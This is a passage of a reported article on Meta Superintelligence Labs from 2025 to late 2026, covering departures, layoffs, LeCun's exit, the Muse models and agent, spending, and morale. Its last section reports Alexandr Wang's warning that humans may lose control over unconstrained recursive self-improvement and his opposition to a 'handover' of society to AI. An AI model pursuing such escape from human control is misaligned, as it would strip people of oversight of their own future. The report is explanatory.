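Whether one or three people left depends on what counts as joining. Wired reported that Verma had spent less than a month at Meta, while Arnold said Verma had never begun a job in TBD Lab. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that during intense recruiting, some people "decide to stay in their current job rather than starting a new one". That seems to describe a recruit who accepted an offer and then backed out.

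It can't describe Agarwal, who had worked at Meta since April and was supposed to move to the new lab. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) called Meta's distinction "PR hair-splitting", which is only partly fair. Meta was right that only one of the people who left had worked at TBD Lab, but it also lost Verma and Agarwal, whom it had chosen for the lab.

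The three people from AGI Foundations are harder to add to any total, because the Journal didn't name them and they may be among Business Insider's eight. According to internal posts that the Journal saw, they announced their departures around 15 August, the date on which some of the shares Meta had promised its staff vested, meaning that they became theirs to keep. People who already want to leave have a good reason to wait for such a date, so it is normal for resignations to cluster around it. The date doesn't explain why these three wanted to leave, but they had heard executives criticise their work throughout the spring.

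Gizmodo's *No Amount of Money Can Make People Want to Work for Zuck* gives a much larger figure, more than two dozen long-serving staff, and attributes it to the Financial Times. That is three times Business Insider's total from the same week, and The Decoder's account of the same Financial Times report doesn't include it. The larger figure may cover more of Meta or be a mistake.

Even eight departures are well under one percent of a division with several thousand roles. In a statement to Business Insider, carried by TipRanks, a Meta spokesperson said that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size" and that most of the eight had been at Meta for years.

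The second half of that reply is less reassuring than Meta seems to have intended. TrendForce's *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Reportedly Hit by Exits After Aggressive AI Hiring Push* (2025) reported that most of the eight had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure. Maher, for example, had worked on PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks, and on Triton, a programming language for GPUs, according to The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*. New recruits training very large models at Meta would depend on systems that people like Maher and Liu understood best.

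### Zhao and the papers from OpenAI

The most serious near-departure was that of Shengjia Zhao, who stayed. Wired reported that before Meta named him chief scientist, he had tried to return to OpenAI and had signed employment papers there. The Financial Times then reported that he had threatened to quit. Meta responded by giving him the chief scientist title, according to four people familiar with the matter, whose account The Decoder summarises.

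Stone replied that Zhao had cofounded the lab and held a leadership role in it from the start. The Decoder pointed out that this doesn't contradict the claim that Zhao nearly left. Stone's account also doesn't fit easily with Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June, which listed Zhao as one of eleven recruits and described only his earlier work, though Zhao may have been leading the research informally by then. Stone did not mention the papers, which were the most specific part of the story and the easiest to deny.

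If the Financial Times was right, all of this took place in the four weeks between Zhao's decision to join in late June and his appointment on 25 July, and Meta would have given him one of the most important jobs in its new lab partly to keep him from leaving. This may also help to explain why Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao would work "directly with me and Alex", since a signed offer from OpenAI would have put him in a good position to ask for access to the chief executive.

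The Financial Times also described friction between Zuckerberg and Wang, with Zuckerberg pressing for faster progress. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, Wang had also irritated some employees. Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact" and blamed "dramatic, navel-gazing busybodies". That denial is too general to settle anything, and disagreement about pace would be unsurprising at a company that had rebuilt its AI division because it was behind. Wang was still in charge in October 2025, when he wrote the memo announcing that month's job cuts.

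### New recruits and long-serving staff

In his own post, Agarwal praised Meta's "talent and compute density" but said he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". The Decoder guessed that pay gaps might have played a part in his decision. Some reports put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes, and these reports could have caused resentment among employees who had spent a decade at the company.

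There is somewhat better evidence that money wasn't always enough to recruit people in the first place. AI staff elsewhere in the industry told Field that some researchers had turned down jobs at Meta, particularly in TBD Lab, because they wanted to work somewhere that shared their values. For some that meant safety, and for others building AI as fast as possible.

Altman, who was competing for the same researchers, had predicted in June that Meta's focus on pay over mission would not "set up a great culture". The return of Knight and Verma to OpenAI is not enough to prove him right. By the Journal's count, more than twenty others had moved from OpenAI to Meta by mid-August.

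## What became of the four groups, October 2025 to December 2026

On 22 October 2025, nine weeks after forming the four groups, Meta made its first cuts to them, telling about 600 people in MSL that they were losing their jobs. They worked in FAIR, the product teams and AI infrastructure, as Nusca reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). TBD Lab, the fourth group, lost nobody and kept hiring. MSL had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so the cut removed about a fifth of the division, or about a sixth if that figure excludes the people who left.

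Wang explained the decision in a memo that Bloomberg reviewed. He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". The decision applied Zuckerberg's idea of "talent density" to the staff he had not recruited himself.

Meta probably didn't cut the jobs mainly to save money. If each job cost half a million dollars a year, cutting 600 would save $300 million, less than half a percent of the roughly $72 billion Meta planned to invest that year. But Wang's argument about needing fewer conversations doesn't explain why he exempted TBD Lab, which would need more of them as it kept hiring. Meta more likely spared the lab because it had just paid heavily for the lab's researchers and needed them to finish its next model.

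### LeCun leaves and FAIR stays

On 11 November the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the conversations, that Yann LeCun had told colleagues he would leave Meta to start a company. In its account of the report, Fortune (2025) noted that LeCun was 65 and had joined Facebook in December 2013 as FAIR's founding director. His company is called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

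LeCun had argued for years, against the prevailing view in the industry, that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence by learning from text, and that machines also need to learn how the physical world behaves. With TBD Lab, Meta spent heavily on the approach he doubted. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, Olson (2025) argued that Zuckerberg had given up looking for the next big shift in AI and was "scrambling to match OpenAI".

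That is a little unfair to Zuckerberg, who had funded LeCun's research for twelve years and still had no competitive language model in 2025. But it fits what had happened to FAIR. In August Wang had assigned FAIR to supply ideas to TBD Lab, and in October he cut FAIR's staff. LeCun could reasonably expect more freedom at his own company.

FAIR kept its name after LeCun left. AI Engineer's 2026 profile, *AI research laboratory*, names Rob Fergus as the leader of FAIR's longer-term research. Some of that research is close to what LeCun wanted. V-JEPA 2, for example, learns from video to predict what happens next. One version can plan movements after training on a limited amount of robot data, and researchers used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects without training for that task. FAIR still publishes papers, code and models, so the August memo did not turn it into a purely internal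 supplier.

In June 2026 Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song as vice president of AI research, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026). Song wants AI agents to do "economically valuable" work and considers many benchmarks irrelevant. Song's title sounds as if it covers FAIR, but it is unclear whether Fergus reports to Song.

### The other three groups

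Journalists have covered TBD Lab and the consumer products closely but have written very little about MSL Infra.

| Group | Head in August 2025 | Latest known head | Latest known use of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Wang, with Zhao directing the research | Wang | September 2026 |
| FAIR | Fergus | Fergus, in 2026 | 2026 |
| Products and Applied Research | Friedman | Friedman, still central to the products in November 2026 | October 2025 |
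| MSL Infra | Ramani | Unclear | August 2025 |

**TBD Lab** never got a permanent name. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, September 2026) still called it that and described it as the center of Zuckerberg's AI strategy, with Wang in charge. Yang Song joined under Shengjia Zhao in September 2025, but it is unclear whether Zhao was still chief scientist by the end of 2026.

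**Products and Applied Research** gained a senior manager five days after the job cuts, when Vishal Shah moved to MSL to lead AI products under Nat Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). Shah had run Meta's work on the metaverse, its shared virtual worlds, for four years. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told his staff about the move in a memo that Road to VR reprinted in *Meta Reportedly Reshapes Metaverse Division Amid Leadership Shifts*. Bosworth used the group's full name and wrote that Shah would also handle "cross-company integrations", which meant getting MSL's work into Meta's apps and devices. Friedman was still closely involved in the products a year later, though the group may have changed its name since.

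**MSL Infra** is the hardest group to follow. It is unclear whether Aparna Ramani still runs it, whether a group of that name still exists, or whether Meta Compute, a later organisation for the company's data centers and computing supply, took over any of its work. Meta kept recruiting for infrastructure. In April 2026, three people who had helped lead Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project, agreed to join Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter and did not place the three in any group.

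There is better evidence that MSL Infra's work overlapped with that of the applied AI organisation Maher Saba set up under Bosworth in March 2026. Wang had asked MSL Infra for data infrastructure in August 2025. In an internal memo quoted in LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026), Saba promised to work with MSL on "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". His unit would have one manager for every 50 other employees. Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026) reports that some of the engineers Meta moved into the unit found the data collection mind-numbing. Saba's unit may have added to MSL Infra's work rather than replaced it.

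Meta made a much larger change in May. It reassigned 7,000 workers, more than twice MSL's entire 2025 staff, to several new groups that would build AI agents, apps and related products, and it planned layoffs for the same week. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) based this on a memo by Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, who promised a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams".

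Meta seems to have kept Wang's basic structure and built new organisations around it, though the employees it moved in May 2026 would have experienced little stability.

### Muse Spark and the end of open by default

TBD Lab's work became public on 8 April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. The company called it "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). The release came a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab and promised models at the frontier "in the next year or so".

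Outside tests mattered more than usual for this launch because, as Fortune recalled, Meta had admitted that some of its published Llama 4 scores came from unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks, and the public version did worse. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark among the top five models.

Muse Spark was also a closed model, and at first few people could use it outside Meta's own products. Sources had told The New York Times in 2025 that Meta's new AI leaders were considering a closed model. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models too, and in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that can run on a personal computer. Meta still releases open-weight models, but no longer its best ones.

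On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in a public preview, with an API that lets other companies' software call the model. In Meta's own tests, it outperformed Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning. Meta did not publish a comparison with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Weiss found that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one open-source coding benchmark. Zuckerberg emphasised price instead, promising strong models "at very low cost".

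Two days earlier MSL had released its first image and video generators, Muse Image and Muse Video. Weiss thought the results impressive. But Meta let people use the tools to alter photos from other people's public Instagram accounts without asking the account holders for permission, and many Instagram users were furious. This mistake was fairly predictable, and it happened even though the August 2025 memo had put the Media and Trust teams in the same group, an arrangement that may have changed by then.

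Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, the same week that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made major announcements. Wang told Axios that the model was "very competitive with frontier models" and that its improvements would help with personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of its models that it described as frontier-class. VentureBeat also credited Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, with frontier performance, but reported that developers could get only Muse Wonder through the API. Rivals had advanced a lot since April, so reaching the frontier in October was a bigger achievement than it would have been then.

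### The Muse agent

The product that best fits Meta's talk of "personal superintelligence" is an agent, also called Muse, that can carry out multi-step tasks for its user. It started as a weekend experiment early in 2026, when Friedman suggested that Mona Sarantakos, now Muse's head of product, try OpenClaw, an existing AI agent. Sarantakos set it up on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, small computer, and connected it to email, a calendar and the family's home automation. By Monday morning, OpenClaw had sorted a week of notices from the children's school and written a briefing for the day. Sarantakos told Friedman that Meta should build something like it.

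Sarantakos described the agent's development in November on Lenny's Podcast, and 凤凰网's *首次专访Muse负责人* (2026) gives a Chinese version of the interview. Development took seven months. A handful of people first worked out what the product should be, without worrying much about reliability. The team then spent a long time on reliability and security, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Over the summer, Meta employees and some outside testers used the agent.

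The developers had no formal project reviews and instead walked into meetings and put the latest prototype on someone's phone. This is close to how Wang had said he wanted people to work when he cut 600 jobs. Sarantakos said that Friedman practically was the team, while Wang ran the models and thought about how to combine research with products. The account is flattering and comes from someone promoting the agent, but it is a rare detailed description of research and products working together as the August memo had intended.

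Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a "secure, private personal AI agent". It quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. The analytics company Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman. 凤凰网 reported that by late November the total had passed 10 million and about a quarter of users opened the agent every day.

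Those numbers are strong for a new app but still small for Meta, whose Meta AI assistant already had a billion monthly users in June 2025. The app is also free to download, and the figures do not measure how many people trust Muse with anything important.

### What it cost

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. These figures cover the whole company, not just MSL, and include the computers that run Instagram's recommendations and the advertising business. But AI accounts for much of the increase, and investors have reacted badly each time Meta raised the estimate.

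Zuckerberg recalled on the Cheeky Pint podcast that in late 2025 Meta was about to write a check for "like $100 billion or $200 billion", and that he asked Wang whether it was going to work. Wang said that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii. He remembered her saying that everything would be fine if the model was good, but that it would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if it failed.

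Wang told this story in October 2026, the week Muse Wonder came out. Li's reported warning illustrates a consequence of the August 2025 structure. Wang had concentrated Meta's best-paid researchers in one small lab, and by the end of 2025 the company's finances depended heavily on that lab's next model. That gave Meta another reason to spare TBD Lab in the October 2025 cuts.

### Wang's first year

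A year after the Scale deal, outside opinion of Wang was mixed. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?*, CNBC wrote that Meta was "at least back on the map in AI" but far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the market. Ralph Schackart, a William Blair analyst who recommends Meta's shares, wanted more evidence that people were using Meta's AI and that the company could make money from it.

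Semafor was harsher in June 2026, arguing that Meta was borrowing heavily to train models that were unlikely to catch up. It also argued that Meta had little use for the best models, because it lacked the business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic and did not seem to want to rent out computing power. Muse Wonder has since weakened the claim that Meta was unlikely to catch up. The doubt about Meta's use for the best models is still fair, though an agent that works for millions of people could use a great deal of computing power.

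Morale at Meta was poor. Bosworth apologised to staff in June for the layoffs and for mistakes in the company's AI work. *Fear and Anger Brew Inside Meta amid AI Frenzy*, an AFP report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, described Meta's models as repeatedly delayed and disappointing even to its own employees. It also quoted a meme from an internal forum that read "0 days since our last nonsense." Weiss wrote that staff felt "whiplashed" by how Wang and Zuckerberg had rebuilt the AI teams.

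Much of this anger was about layoffs, reassignments and data collection across Meta, and Wang did not control all of those. For instance, the applied AI unit reported to Bosworth. The case for Wang rests mainly on what his division shipped after April, but better models do not address the complaint that Meta lost experienced people and a good deal of goodwill along the way.

Researchers kept joining and leaving MSL. Luke Metz joined in late August 2026 and began reporting to Wang, according to a source cited in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI in early 2026.

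About two weeks later, Andrew Tulloch, a researcher Meta had hired from Thinking Machines, was leaving TBD Lab after about eleven months. Tulloch was known as one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, but the very large pay package that had brought him to Meta was not enough to keep him there for a year. A person briefed on the matter told Albergotti that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Muse was released. That suggests a fairly orderly exit, but his reasons are unclear.

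### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving soon and that humanity's response over the next year would matter enormously. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

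Wang was mainly worried about control. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limits, or over an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticised colleagues in the industry for "lazy thinking" that treats such an outcome as inevitable, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

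In August 2025, Wang made superintelligence the goal of TBD Lab. He believed it was approaching and treated that as a reason to move faster. Fifteen months later he was just as sure it was coming, but he now wanted the industry to leave its "default path".

The two statements can be reconciled. Wang objected to self-improvement without constraints, not to all work on more capable AI. He said he wanted technology that gives people "greater agency and empowerment", which is close to Meta's idea of personal superintelligence. It is harder to tell where acceptable superintelligence ends and the kind he fears begins. The quoted passages contain no such limit, and no commitment about what TBD Lab itself would refuse to build.
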